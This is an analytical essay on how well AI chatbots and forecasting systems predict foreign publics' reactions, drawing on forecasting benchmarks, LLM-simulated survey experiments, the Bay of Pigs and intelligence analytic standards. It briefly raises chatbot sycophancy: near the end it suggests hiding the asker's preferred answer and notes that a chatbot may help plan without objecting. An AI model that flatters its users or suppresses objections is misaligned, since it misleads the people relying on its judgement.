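On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a website where people estimate the probability of future events, and the cup had hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and the points went to whoever was closest to the truth for longest. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, estimates that he built the winning system in less than 150 hours. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions looked only about four months ahead.

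Metaculus also runs a harder test, in which ten professional forecasters face the ten leading bots on the same questions. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' probabilities. The bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If an event happens after the bots gave it 66% and the professionals 70%, the bots score −5.9. Their average in the second quarter of 2025 was −20.03. In summer 2026 it was −0.26, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). That makes it a statistical tie, although too few questions have been asked to prove that the teams are equally good. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

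A second benchmark, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that in July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, and that the questions are unlike the novel, data-poor problems that decision-makers bring. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices the model was shown.

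The Metaculus comparison answers the first objection, because its professionals make new forecasts every season. The other two objections matter more to an official. Copying a market price makes sense where a market exists, but few people bet on how the citizens of a small dictatorship would react to a coup.

### How a forecasting system differs from a chat answer

Most of these systems put an ordinary model, such as GPT or Claude, inside a "scaffold", a program that takes it through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Cassi's system, which led ForecastBench in July, breaks a question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. It filters the results for relevance and recency, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model analyse their reasoning before it gives a final probability. The bot that won Metaculus' spring tournament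 runs several research tools in parallel and combines the forecasts from multiple runs.

Metaculus' own bots use a short prompt that anyone could copy. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario each that ends in "no" and "yes". The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

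Combining forecasts helps for the same reason that averaging polls does, but only if the forecasts are good. In the summer comparison, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten.

An official who asks a chatbot usually gets the result of a single run, perhaps with a quick search, in a sentence such as "many would probably celebrate", where "probably" could mean 55% or 95%. This is partly easy to fix, because ordinary models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Officials could also use the specialised systems. The start-up FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars per forecast, Hindustan Times reports, and its rival Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

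### Foreign elections, approval ratings and protests

None of these contests published separate scores for approval ratings, foreign elections or protests. Metaculus included elections and geopolitics in its spring questions, but it broke down the published scores by question type. The bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and better on numerical ones (3.47). That difference may well be chance, because there were only 21 numerical questions. If it is real, bots may be better suited to forecasting a leader's next rating than whether a protest will break out.

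ForecastBench takes some of its questions from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, and mixes them with questions about share prices and economic statistics. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, comes closest to judging how well language models forecast politics. In 2025 he thought they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close. He works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, so he knows the subject but also has a stake in it.

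Some older results overstate how well chatbots forecast. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* simulated the 2021 Czech parliamentary election, and the errors of the GPT-4o models were in the range of those of late pre-election polls. OpenAI trained those models long after the election, so their training data may have included the result.

Research on protest suggests that general discontent is a weak predictor of unrest. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026), a study of roadblocks in Bolivia, describes earlier work on Twitter posts from Egypt during the Arab Spring. That work found that a rise in posts explicitly anticipating a protest helped to predict one, but it found no significant evidence that the overall volume of political activity did. Another team, which tried to predict unrest a year ahead from hundreds of indicators, found that the most robust predictors were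 earlier unrest, food prices and the spread of mobile phones. An official worried about riots might learn more by asking a chatbot what protest organisers are planning than by asking how many people dislike the president.

### Predicting how people respond to a message

Experiments offer a cleaner test of whether a model can predict reactions. Researchers show a message to one random group and not to another, and the difference between the groups' answers is the message's effect. For their 2024 paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. The correlation stayed high for studies that were unpublished at the model's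 training cut-off, so the presence of results in its training data can't explain it.

The study appeared in Nature in 2026, when GPT-4 was long out of date. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points to its finding that the predicted effects were about twice as big as the real ones. Predictions can be this far off and still correlate highly with the real effects. If three speeches raise support for a policy by 2, 4 and 6 points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is a perfect 1. An official could trust that model to pick the best speech but would expect twice the actual benefit. In the study, averaging GPT-4's predictions with people's worked better than using either alone.

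All 70 experiments were American, and accuracy elsewhere is less certain. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) correctly predicted 78% of outcomes in 276 real-world economics experiments, but their method had trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Simulating Public Opinion*, which reviews a version of this work with 319 experiments, notes that accuracy was worse in non-Western contexts.

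The widest international test is in Li and Ji's *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026). They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small language models simulated each participant's responses, and two ordinary statistical regressions predicted the same responses for comparison.

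| Average error, in points on a 100-point scale | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| People's answers | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 |
| The effect of the message | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The models reproduced what people said almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors about what would change people's answers were twice as large. Across countries, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated (correlation 0.10). So a chatbot that accurately estimates a president's unpopularity in the survey tests described earlier may still be bad at predicting how people would respond to the president's removal.

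The models did worst on behaviour, which the experiment measured by having people do a tedious task to get trees planted. Among real participants, belief in climate change was barely correlated with how much of the task they did (0.11). Among simulated participants the correlation was 0.39, and one set of instructions raised it to 0.75. The models exaggerated how far people act on their opinions. If chatbots make the same mistake about politics, they will overestimate how many of a dictator's opponents would go out and celebrate or fight.

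Results were not consistently worse for poorer countries in this study, which is mildly encouraging. But Li and Ji tested only climate messages and lightweight models, and the regressions were fitted to real participants' answers, which an official wouldn't have before an invasion. Extra training may also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on responses from 210 past experiments and got better predictions for studies left out of the training.

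### Why forecasts with an "if" are hard to check

Most contest questions are about what will happen, not what would happen if some other event occurred. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions of the second kind, and they did significantly worse on them, Astral Codex Ten reports. Models have improved a great deal since then, but in November 2026 experts at the institute still thought AI was worse at these questions than the top superforecasters. They expect better measurements within a few months.

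A forecast of how the public would react to an event can't be checked if the event never happens. Prediction markets refund the bets in such cases. A government has a further problem because its own decisions determine which forecasts get tested.

Suppose a chatbot assesses 100 possible operations abroad, and local people would in fact welcome 50 of them. The chatbot can't tell which, so it puts the chance of a welcome at 70% for half of the operations and 30% for the other half, more or less at random. The government carries out the 50 operations with encouraging forecasts, and people welcome 25. Anyone who checks will see that the 70% forecasts came true only half of the time. The 30% forecasts were just as wrong, since people would have welcomed 25 of those operations too, but no one can check them because those operations never took place.

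A conditional forecast can also be correct but misleading. An official might ask, "If the president falls this year, will crowds celebrate?" A president is most likely to fall when the public and the army have already turned against him, and crowds probably would celebrate then. That forecast is little help in predicting how people would react if foreign troops seized a president whose army was still loyal. The official has to specify how the president falls, and even then can't rerun events to see what difference the method made. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

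One partial check works without waiting for any outcome. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, including its forecasts of share prices several years away. An official could do the same. If a chatbot gives a president a 10% chance of falling, and puts the chance of riots at 80% if he falls and 20% if he doesn't, the overall chance of riots has to be

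0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

If the chatbot answers 40% when asked directly, at least one of its four numbers is wrong. This check can expose a bad forecaster, but passing it doesn't show that a chatbot forecasts well, because consistent numbers can also be wrong.

### How to build a track record

The usual measure is the Brier score, which *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) defines as the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Here are ten invented forecasts that an embassy might collect from a chatbot over a year.

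| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling party wins the most seats | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| President's next approval rating is above 50% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Dock workers strike within a month | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| Most people in a named poll support the ceasefire | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| At least 10,000 people protest against the new cabinet | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Turnout exceeds 60% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
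| President's rating falls 5 points after the tax rise | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| Parliament removes the prime minister by June | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Army imposes a curfew | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Opposition boycotts the election | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The squared errors add up to 1.80, so the Brier score is 0.18. That is better than answering 50% every time, though two confident mistakes about strikes and protests account for nearly two-thirds of the total. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report that GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on ForecastBench in October 2025. But those were different questions, and easy questions produce low scores. The embassy would learn more by having one of its own staff forecast the same ten events.

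The table also gives some early evidence about calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often forecasts prove right. The five forecasts of 70% or more average 80%, and three of them came true. Five forecasts are too few to show that the chatbot is overconfident, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about 26% of the time. If 30 out of 50 forecasts at 80% came true, the chance of a result that low would be about 1 in 1,000, and the embassy could safely conclude that the chatbot was overconfident.

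Grok's single correct prediction about Maduro can't go into such a table because no probability for it is public. Its squared error would have been 0.0025 if Grok had given a probability of 95%, and 0.16 if it had given 60%.

### Turning "many would celebrate" into a question with an answer

Forecasting contests need questions that a named source can settle by a given date. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* gives "Will 2027 be especially hot?" as a poor question and suggests asking whether a particular NASA data set will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record.

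In December 2025 an official could have asked Grok: "If American forces capture Maduro by 31 January, will the first face-to-face survey of at least 1,000 adults in Venezuela, completed within 30 days of the capture, find that at least half support it?" This wording replaces "many" with a number and excludes the crowds in Florida. The official would also need to specify in advance that the question is void if there is no capture or no such survey. Fear could still distort the result, because the survey measures what people tell an interviewer. Street celebrations in Caracas would need a separate question, with a minimum crowd size and a named news agency to judge whether it was reached.

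Asking about several thresholds reveals more than asking about one. Suppose Grok had given a 90% chance that support would be at least 40%, a 65% chance of at least 50%, a 35% chance of at least 60% and a 10% chance of at least 70%. Gold Glove's survey met the conditions and found 55% support, which passed the first two thresholds but not the last two, so the forecasts' average Brier score would have been about 0.07. The forecast should also specify the exact survey question. If the official hadn't specified it and had accepted a telephone poll, Meganálisis's finding that 92% were grateful to Trump would have passed all four thresholds.

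## How intelligence agencies judge a leader's support, and where a chatbot's answer fits

Long before chatbots, governments were predicting how foreign publics would react to events, and the United States got Cuba badly wrong. In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. The plan relied on other Cubans rising up to join them. Hardly anyone did, and Castro's forces defeated the exiles within three days. Eleven months earlier, an American institute had asked Cubans about Castro's government and found that most preferred it to the previous one.

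### The Cuban poll of 1960

Lloyd Free directed the survey for the Institute for International Social Research in Princeton, which he had founded with the psychologist Hadley Cantril. Interviewers questioned 992 adults aged 20 or over face to face, all in urban areas, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Cantril (1965)*.

A pro-Castro article from 1960, which the American socialist newspaper The Militant later reprinted, gives the main results. Of the respondents, 86% thought conditions were better than under Fulgencio Batista, the dictator Castro had overthrown. Another 8% thought they were worse, 3% saw no difference and 3% gave no opinion. The most common reasons for satisfaction were land reform (26%), schools and the literacy campaign (18%), and concern for workers, farmers and the poor (17%).

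The article treats the 86% as support for Castro's government, but the figure, as the article reports it, comes from a comparison with Batista. Someone could prefer Castro to a hated dictator without thinking that Castro was doing a good job. The comparison is yet another measure of popularity, and it probably makes him look more popular than he was.

The margin of error is about 2 points, but the poll covered only cities, and about two in five Cubans lived in the countryside. Even if no rural Cubans had preferred Castro to Batista, the national figure would have been 0.6 × 86%, or about 52%. The true figure was probably much higher, since peasants were receiving land. The missing rural population therefore makes the exact number unreliable but casts little doubt on the conclusion that most Cubans preferred the new government.

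A reader could easily miss this gap. The catalogue entry for the archived data, the Institute for International Social Research's *Attitudes of Cubans, 1960* (1984), lists the population surveyed as "Population of Cuba". A chatbot that retrieved only that page could reasonably call the survey national.

### Who knew about the poll

According to Spartacus Educational's *Hadley Cantril*, Free and Cantril carried out the poll for President Eisenhower and the CIA, and John F. Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, did not receive it until after the landing. In this account, the report got lost between two administrations. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare instead list the poll, along with the views of the State Department's Cuba desk, among the evidence that the planners ignored. Both accounts are brief and second-hand, so it remains unclear who at the CIA had read the poll.

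However, anyone in the new administration could have found the survey's result in a newspaper library. The article in The Militant quotes Peter Edson, a columnist who had written about the survey in the New York World Telegram, a strongly anti-Castro paper. Edson concluded that if the survey was at all accurate, nobody should expect the regime to fall soon.

### What the planners assumed instead

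After the defeat, the CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, investigated the agency for almost six months. He found that Richard Bissell, who ran the operation, had assumed the shock of the invasion would trigger an uprising. The agency had "no intelligence evidence" that significant numbers of Cubans could or would join the invaders, according to the National Security Archive (2026). Bissell's office wrote a rebuttal of Kirkpatrick's findings.

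The CIA's analysts had doubted that an uprising was likely. On 27 January 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the agency's Board of National Estimates, sent the CIA's director a secret memorandum on whether time was on the American side. Kent expected Castro to keep losing popular support but grow stronger, because his security forces and his control of daily life were becoming more effective. Kent's board did not know about the invasion plan, according to a chronology reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation. It could therefore assess Cuba in general but not how Cubans would react to the invasion.

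Kent's argument is more useful to a modern official than Free's 86%. If someone had asked a chatbot in early 1961 whether Castro was losing popularity, the correct answer might well have been yes, and it would have encouraged the invasion. An American intelligence estimate of March 1962, available from History in Pieces (2014), described popular enthusiasm as steadily waning and put Castro's "positive support" at no less than a quarter of the population. That figure is a minimum for active support, so it can't be compared with the 86% to show how far his support fell. But even if three-quarters of Cubans had lost their enthusiasm by the time of the landing, very few were in a position to act against him.

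For the same reason, the lack of an uprising in April 1961 does not prove that Castro was popular. His police rounded up thousands of suspected opponents as the invasion began, and people who wanted him gone had little warning and few weapons.

The Bay of Pigs landing may also have helped Castro. According to the National Security Archive, Che Guevara thanked an American official, Richard Goodwin, a few months later for the invasion, calling it a political victory that had let the government consolidate. Guevara had an obvious motive to say so, but the effect he described resembles the rise in Ukrainians' trust in Zelensky after Trump attacked him.

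Vice-President Dick Cheney made a similar prediction a few days before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, saying on television that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators. CNM's *Groupthink and Presidential Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, attributes the same belief about Cubans to Kennedy. Iraq turned out differently from Cuba, in that some Iraqis cheered that April as a statue of Saddam Hussein came down in Baghdad, but by the summer others were fighting an insurgency. Cheney's forecast was partly right about the first few days but of little use for the following years. "Many would celebrate" has the same weakness, because it leaves out how long they would celebrate.

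### Where agencies get their evidence

Intelligence agencies rarely depend on a single kind of evidence about a foreign public, because each kind leaves out different people.

| Source | What it can add | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned polls | Numbers for a whole population, on questions the government chooses | Misses closed areas and people who refuse; fear raises support for the leader |
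| Embassy reporting | Motives, local context, what politicians say in private | Overrepresents the capital, the educated and people willing to meet diplomats |
| Agents | Plans and worries inside the government | Reflects a small circle; pay and self-interest reward dramatic reports |
| Intercepts | What people say when they think nobody is listening | Covers chosen targets, mostly officials, who may lie to each other |
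| Social media | Speed, and early signs of a new grievance | Overrepresents the young, the angry, exiles and paid accounts |
| Election data | Millions of choices, often made in secret | Fraud, boycotts and banned candidates; goes out of date |

Unlike a chatbot, a commissioned poll can answer a question nobody has asked before. President Kennedy asked the United States Information Agency, the government's overseas information service, how Castro stood in the rest of Latin America and whether American officials were helping Castro by talking about him. In *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the United States Information Agency (Wilson)*, Donald Wilson proposed a survey of 300 people per city for $7,000, with results within thirty days.

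*Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency (Murrow)* later reported the results of 400 interviews in each of four cities, with additional data from Mexico City. Opinions of Castro, already low in January, had slipped slightly by November. People, especially educated people, also thought he had less influence when they heard less about him from top American officials. Kennedy could not have learned that from a summary of older polls. But the survey covered only city dwellers outside Cuba, so it did not show what Cubans thought.

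Polling inside Cuba remained difficult for decades. In 2006 Gallup interviewed 1,000 people, but only in Havana and Santiago. Rios and Crabtree, in *Just One in Four Urban Cubans Satisfied With Personal Freedoms*, describe a population deeply unhappy about its lack of freedom. Yet in the same survey more people approved of Castro's leadership than disapproved, according to the International Republican Institute's *New York Times features IRI Cuba Poll*. American officials could have used different results from that survey to support opposite policies.

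The institute, which promotes democracy abroad largely with American government money, later surveyed every Cuban province but interviewed only 587 people. It interviewed them in person because so many Cubans had no telephone. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 points. The sponsor probably matters more than the margin of error, since Cubans had good reason to be careful with strangers asking political questions, and the institute had reason to hope for discontent.

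The State Department took over the US Information Agency's polling work in 1999. Its Office of Opinion Research, part of the department's intelligence bureau, has commissioned surveys abroad from local firms. The department reorganised in 2025, so an official should ask the bureau whether anyone still polls the country in question and when the last survey was.

Even a good poll takes time, and events can overtake it. Pew Research Center's *What happens when war breaks out in the middle of a survey?* (2026) describes how Pew measured changes in opinion after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, just as its annual survey of dozens of countries was starting. Pew had about 1,000 respondents in most countries. If a quarter of them answered in a given week, the margin of error for that week would be about 6 points, too wide to detect most changes. Instead of comparing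 weeks, Pew used a regression to estimate how answers changed with the interview date across the whole sample, controlling for age, sex and education. Views of the United States worsened significantly during the fieldwork in Greece, India, Italy and Kenya, among other countries, but not in Spain or Germany.

These results show that the same attack can change opinion in one country and barely change it in another where people were already hostile. An official would therefore need a separate forecast for each country. The results concern other countries' opinions of the United States, so they can't show how Iranians reacted.

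Officials often lack embassy reporting in the places where they most want it. The United States broke off relations with Cuba in January 1961, three months before the Bay of Pigs landing, and withdrew its diplomats from Caracas in 2019, more than six years before Trump asked Grok about Maduro. Officials are most tempted to ask a chatbot when they have no embassy to ask, but a government hostile enough to lose its American embassy often makes polling hard too, so the chatbot may have little information to draw on.

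Agents can report what a president's own officials think of the president's chances, which no poll will show, but they can also make up their reports. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at RAND, writes in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2026) that agents may do this because they have lost access to secrets, fear dismissal, want more money or are working for the other side. Language models make invention easier. An agent can give a model the names of colleagues, the structure of the ministry and past reports, and get back plausible new stories to sell.

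Mulligan gives no examples of agents who have done this, and his article is mainly about what officers should do. He also doesn't discuss how it could make a chatbot's answer look independently confirmed. If an agent reports that the army despises the president, and a chatbot gives the same answer, they may agree only because the agent asked a chatbot too.

### The CIA's imitation leaders

The CIA has developed a chatbot for the related task of understanding foreign leaders and predicting their behaviour. The tool took about two years to develop and lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to a New York Times article republished in The Star as *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). Teams of analysts have long profiled leaders using spies' reports and public information, and the chatbot now helps with that work. It presumably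 draws on the same material, though the article does not list its inputs.

Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised the tool as an example of fast and cheap development. The article reports no test of the tool's accuracy and no limits on its use. Analysts could test its accuracy by asking the virtual president to predict a dozen of the real one's coming decisions, recording the answers, and scoring them as forecasters do.

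Imitating a leader is a different task from estimating the leader's popularity. If an analyst asked a chatbot imitating Maduro whether Venezuelans loved him, a perfect imitation would presumably say yes, as Maduro does in public, even though that answer would be a very poor estimate of public opinion.

A chatbot's answer might still be useful, because leaders act on what they believe about their own support. A president who wrongly thinks the people will defend the government may refuse an offer of exile, and one who wrongly thinks everyone is disloyal may order arrests. An analyst therefore has to distinguish between what the leader claims, what the leader privately believes, and what the public thinks. A chatbot trained largely on speeches would have the most information about what the leader claims.

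### What the analytic standards require

The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets nine standards for how American intelligence analysts present a judgement. The table applies the most relevant ones to Grok's reported answer, shortened here to "Maduro is deeply unpopular and many would celebrate."

| Standard | The reported answer | What an analyst would have to add |
|---|---|---|
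| Describe the sources and how good they are | No source | The 2024 vote tallies, the mid-2025 Gallup poll, and the likely effect of fear on the poll |
| Express and explain uncertainty | "Many" has no number; "probably", if Grok used it, has no range | A probability, and the reasons for doubt |
| Separate evidence from assumptions and judgements | Presents an observation about now and a forecast in one breath | Evidence on Maduro's ratings, then a separate judgement about the reaction to his capture |
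| Consider alternatives | None | Fear keeps people at home; an attack on Caracas angers even Maduro's opponents |
| Be relevant and address implications | Covers the first days | Who would govern, and whether Venezuelans would accept them |
| Explain changes from earlier judgements | None | Whether opinion had moved since the last assessment, and why |

Grok's full reply may have supplied some of this, but what reached the public, and perhaps what Trump remembered, did not include it.

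The directive also ties words to numbers. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95%, and "roughly even chance" 45 to 55%. It distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence. An analyst can think an event 70% likely and have little confidence in that figure, because a single new report might change it to 40%. Here is how an analyst might have written the answer in December 2025:

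> Most Venezuelan adults very likely disapprove of Maduro. Published tallies from the July 2024 election gave him 30% of the vote. Gallup found 37% approval in mid-2025, and fear probably raised that figure. If American forces captured him in a short raid with few civilian deaths, more adults in Venezuela would likely support the capture than oppose it. Confidence in this judgement is low because most survey questions have been about an invasion or American action in general. Emigrants would almost certainly celebrate in public. People in Caracas would probably stay indoors while the security forces remained in place. An attack could instead turn some of Maduro's opponents against the United States. Early signs would include opposition leaders condemning the raid.

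Hindsight made this much easier to write and shaped its wording, but every source in it existed before the raid. It takes about a minute to read and would have given Trump several follow-up questions to ask.

Following the standards lets other people find the weak point in a judgement. A reader of the text above could object that Gallup's poll was too old or that the assumption of few deaths was optimistic, whereas "many would celebrate" gives no source or assumption to challenge. Following the standards does not make a judgement correct, though. An analyst can still cite weak sources carefully, attach a precise probability to a guess and list an alternative only to dismiss it.

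If an official asks a chatbot for an assessment that meets Directive 203, the answer will probably include sources, probabilities and alternatives whether or not the model has any basis for them, so the official still has to open and read the sources.

In October 2024, the Biden administration also issued a framework that barred US agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they gave readers enough warning to recognise it as such. The Trump administration ordered a review of its predecessor's AI policies in January 2025, so officials would need to check which rules their agency now applies. Such rules govern what agencies produce, so a president who asks Grok directly gets neither the warning nor the protection of the analytic standards.

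### Why a chatbot is rarely a second source

Two sources that agree are more convincing than one, but only if they could have disagreed. Suppose two estimates of a leader's approval rating each have a typical error of *s* points, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. The average of the two estimates has a typical error of

*s* × √((1 + *r*) / 2)

If *s* is 8 points and the errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), the average is off by 5.7 points. If *r* is 0.9, the average is off by 7.8 points, so the second source barely improves the estimate.

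Asking more chatbots doesn't help much either. For *n* estimates the formula becomes *s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*). If the errors of ten chatbots had a correlation of 0.9, their average would be off by 7.6 points, which is worse than the average of two unrelated sources. The 0.9 is only an illustration, because nobody has published the correlation for questions about foreign leaders. But the correlation may well be high, since adding Claude to GPT barely improved Morris and colleagues' simulated poll.

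The same problem arises when a chatbot agrees with a poll it has read. Suppose the latest poll has a typical error of 4 points and a chatbot's estimate has one of 8, with a correlation of 0.5 because the chatbot relies partly on that poll. Averaging them gives

½ × √(4² + 8² + 2 × 0.5 × 4 × 8) ≈ 5.3

The average is less accurate than the poll alone. With these numbers, the best weight for the chatbot's estimate is zero. In general, an official should ignore the less accurate of two estimates if the correlation between their errors is at least as large as the better estimate's error divided by the worse one's, which here is 4/8.

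Officials won't know how correlated their sources' errors are, but they can often trace where the sources overlap. An embassy cable, a think-tank briefing and a chatbot's answer may all rely on the same Gallup poll. A desk officer may have used ChatGPT to draft the briefing that a minister then checks with ChatGPT. Officials need a second source with different weaknesses from the first. Fear distorts interviews more than secret ballots, so the vote tallies in Venezuela were a stronger check on Gallup than another firm's interviews would have been.

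A chatbot can still help by finding evidence the official didn't know about. If it finds a local university's survey that nobody in the ministry had read, the official can cite the survey itself as a new source.

### Human advisers also flatter and err

Defenders of chatbots can fairly point out that experienced people planned the Bay of Pigs invasion. The psychologist Irving Janis argued in *Groupthink* that Kennedy's advisers valued agreement so highly that they stopped examining the plan. They believed Castro was not clever enough to put down an uprising in support of the exiles, and none of them questioned the CIA's planners about it.

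Some people did have doubts. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, sent Kennedy a memorandum strongly objecting to the plan but kept quiet in the meetings, and later reproached himself for his silence. Robert Kennedy took him aside at a birthday party and told him not to push any further, because the president had made up his mind. Secretary of State Dean Rusk failed to pass on the objections of three officials who had learned of the plan, including Murrow, whose agency ran the government's surveys abroad.

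Janis relied partly on accounts written after the Bay of Pigs defeat, when the people involved had reason to remember having doubts, but Schlesinger's memorandum was written before it. The evidence that human advisers can suppress bad news is at least as strong as the evidence that chatbots do.

A chatbot has some advantages over Schlesinger. It has no career to protect, and nobody can take it aside at a party and urge it to keep quiet. It can also list ten objections at any hour without holding up a meeting. A junior official who is afraid to challenge the president could pass on a chatbot's objection without presenting it as their own. Chatbots sometimes contradict powerful people, as America.gov did when users asked it about Trump's claims.

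But a chatbot's willingness to object depends heavily on how someone asks. Schlesinger thought the invasion was a mistake and said so in a memorandum to Kennedy, who didn't want to hear it. A chatbot asked to help plan the landing might have helped without objecting. Objections that take no effort to produce are also easy to ignore, particularly if the chatbot finds ten in every plan. Kennedy went ahead even though he already had Schlesinger's objections.

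Secrecy also makes chatbots harder to use. Kent's board could not judge how Cubans would react to an invasion it didn't know about, and a chatbot that doesn't know the real plan has the same problem. But typing the plan into a commercial service would reveal it to a company. Even asking "How would people react if we captured their president?" would reveal a lot. An agency can avoid this by running a model on its own secure computers, but the model would also need access to recent news and polls.

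The fairest comparison is between an official with good advisers and one with the same advisers plus a chatbot. The chatbot probably helps if the official uses it to find evidence and look for weaknesses in the plan, but it does harm if it replaces a person who would have objected.

### A procedure for officials

An official with an hour to spare can get most of the benefit and avoid the worst mistakes by working through these steps.

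1. **Write down the decision first.** Note what the government would do if the leader's support turned out to be 30%, and what it would do at 70%. If the two plans are the same, the rating doesn't matter and the official needs to ask something else. Note a personal estimate too, before seeing the chatbot's.

2. **Ask about the rating, the reaction and the plan separately**, each in a new conversation. For example:
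   - "What did the latest independent polls find about how many adults in the country approve of the president?"
   - "If the president left office in this specified way by this date, what is the probability that a majority of adults living in the country would support it in a face-to-face survey within a month?"
   - "What share of adults in the country have told pollsters they would support foreign military action, and what exactly did the pollsters ask?"

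A colleague who doesn't know which answer the official prefers should type the question, because hiding the asker's view worked best against sycophancy.

3. **Demand the details that make an answer checkable.** For each poll, these are the firm, the sponsor, the interview dates, the mode, the sample size, the areas left out and the exact question. For a forecast, they are a probability, the assumptions behind it and what would change it. Tell the chatbot that "no reliable poll exists" is an acceptable answer.

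4. **Open the original survey.** Confirm the number, then look for the missing people, such as the rural Cubans in Free's poll. Work out how far the national figure could move if the missing people all disagreed.

5. **Find one source with different weaknesses**, such as election tallies, a list experiment or a diplomat who has recently travelled outside the capital. Trace where each got its information. If they all lead back to the same survey, count them as one.

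6. **Ask for the case against the plan.** A useful prompt is: "It is a year later and the public has turned against this operation. Explain what went wrong." Give the answer to someone who knows the country and ask which parts are plausible. The chatbot may produce a convincing story about a tribe, party or general of no importance.

7. **Save everything**: the prompt, the model's name and version, the date, and the full answer.

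If the steps produce conflicting figures, the official should report the range and explain why the figures differ. For instance, averaging the Meganálisis and Gold Glove results would have produced a number that measured neither gratitude to Trump nor support for the raid.

How much evidence officials need also depends on what is at stake. A chatbot's answer is enough for deciding which polls to read, which questions to send to an embassy or whether to commission a survey. If the answer is wrong, officials lose a few hours or the price of some interviews.

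A chatbot's answer should never be the sole basis for deciding whether to use force, arm an opposition, encourage people to rise up, recognise a new government or assume that a population will accept an occupation. Asking again the next day can't reverse those decisions, and other people suffer if the answer is wrong. At the Bay of Pigs in 1961, Cuban exiles suffered the consequences of a mistaken forecast made in Washington about how other Cubans would react.
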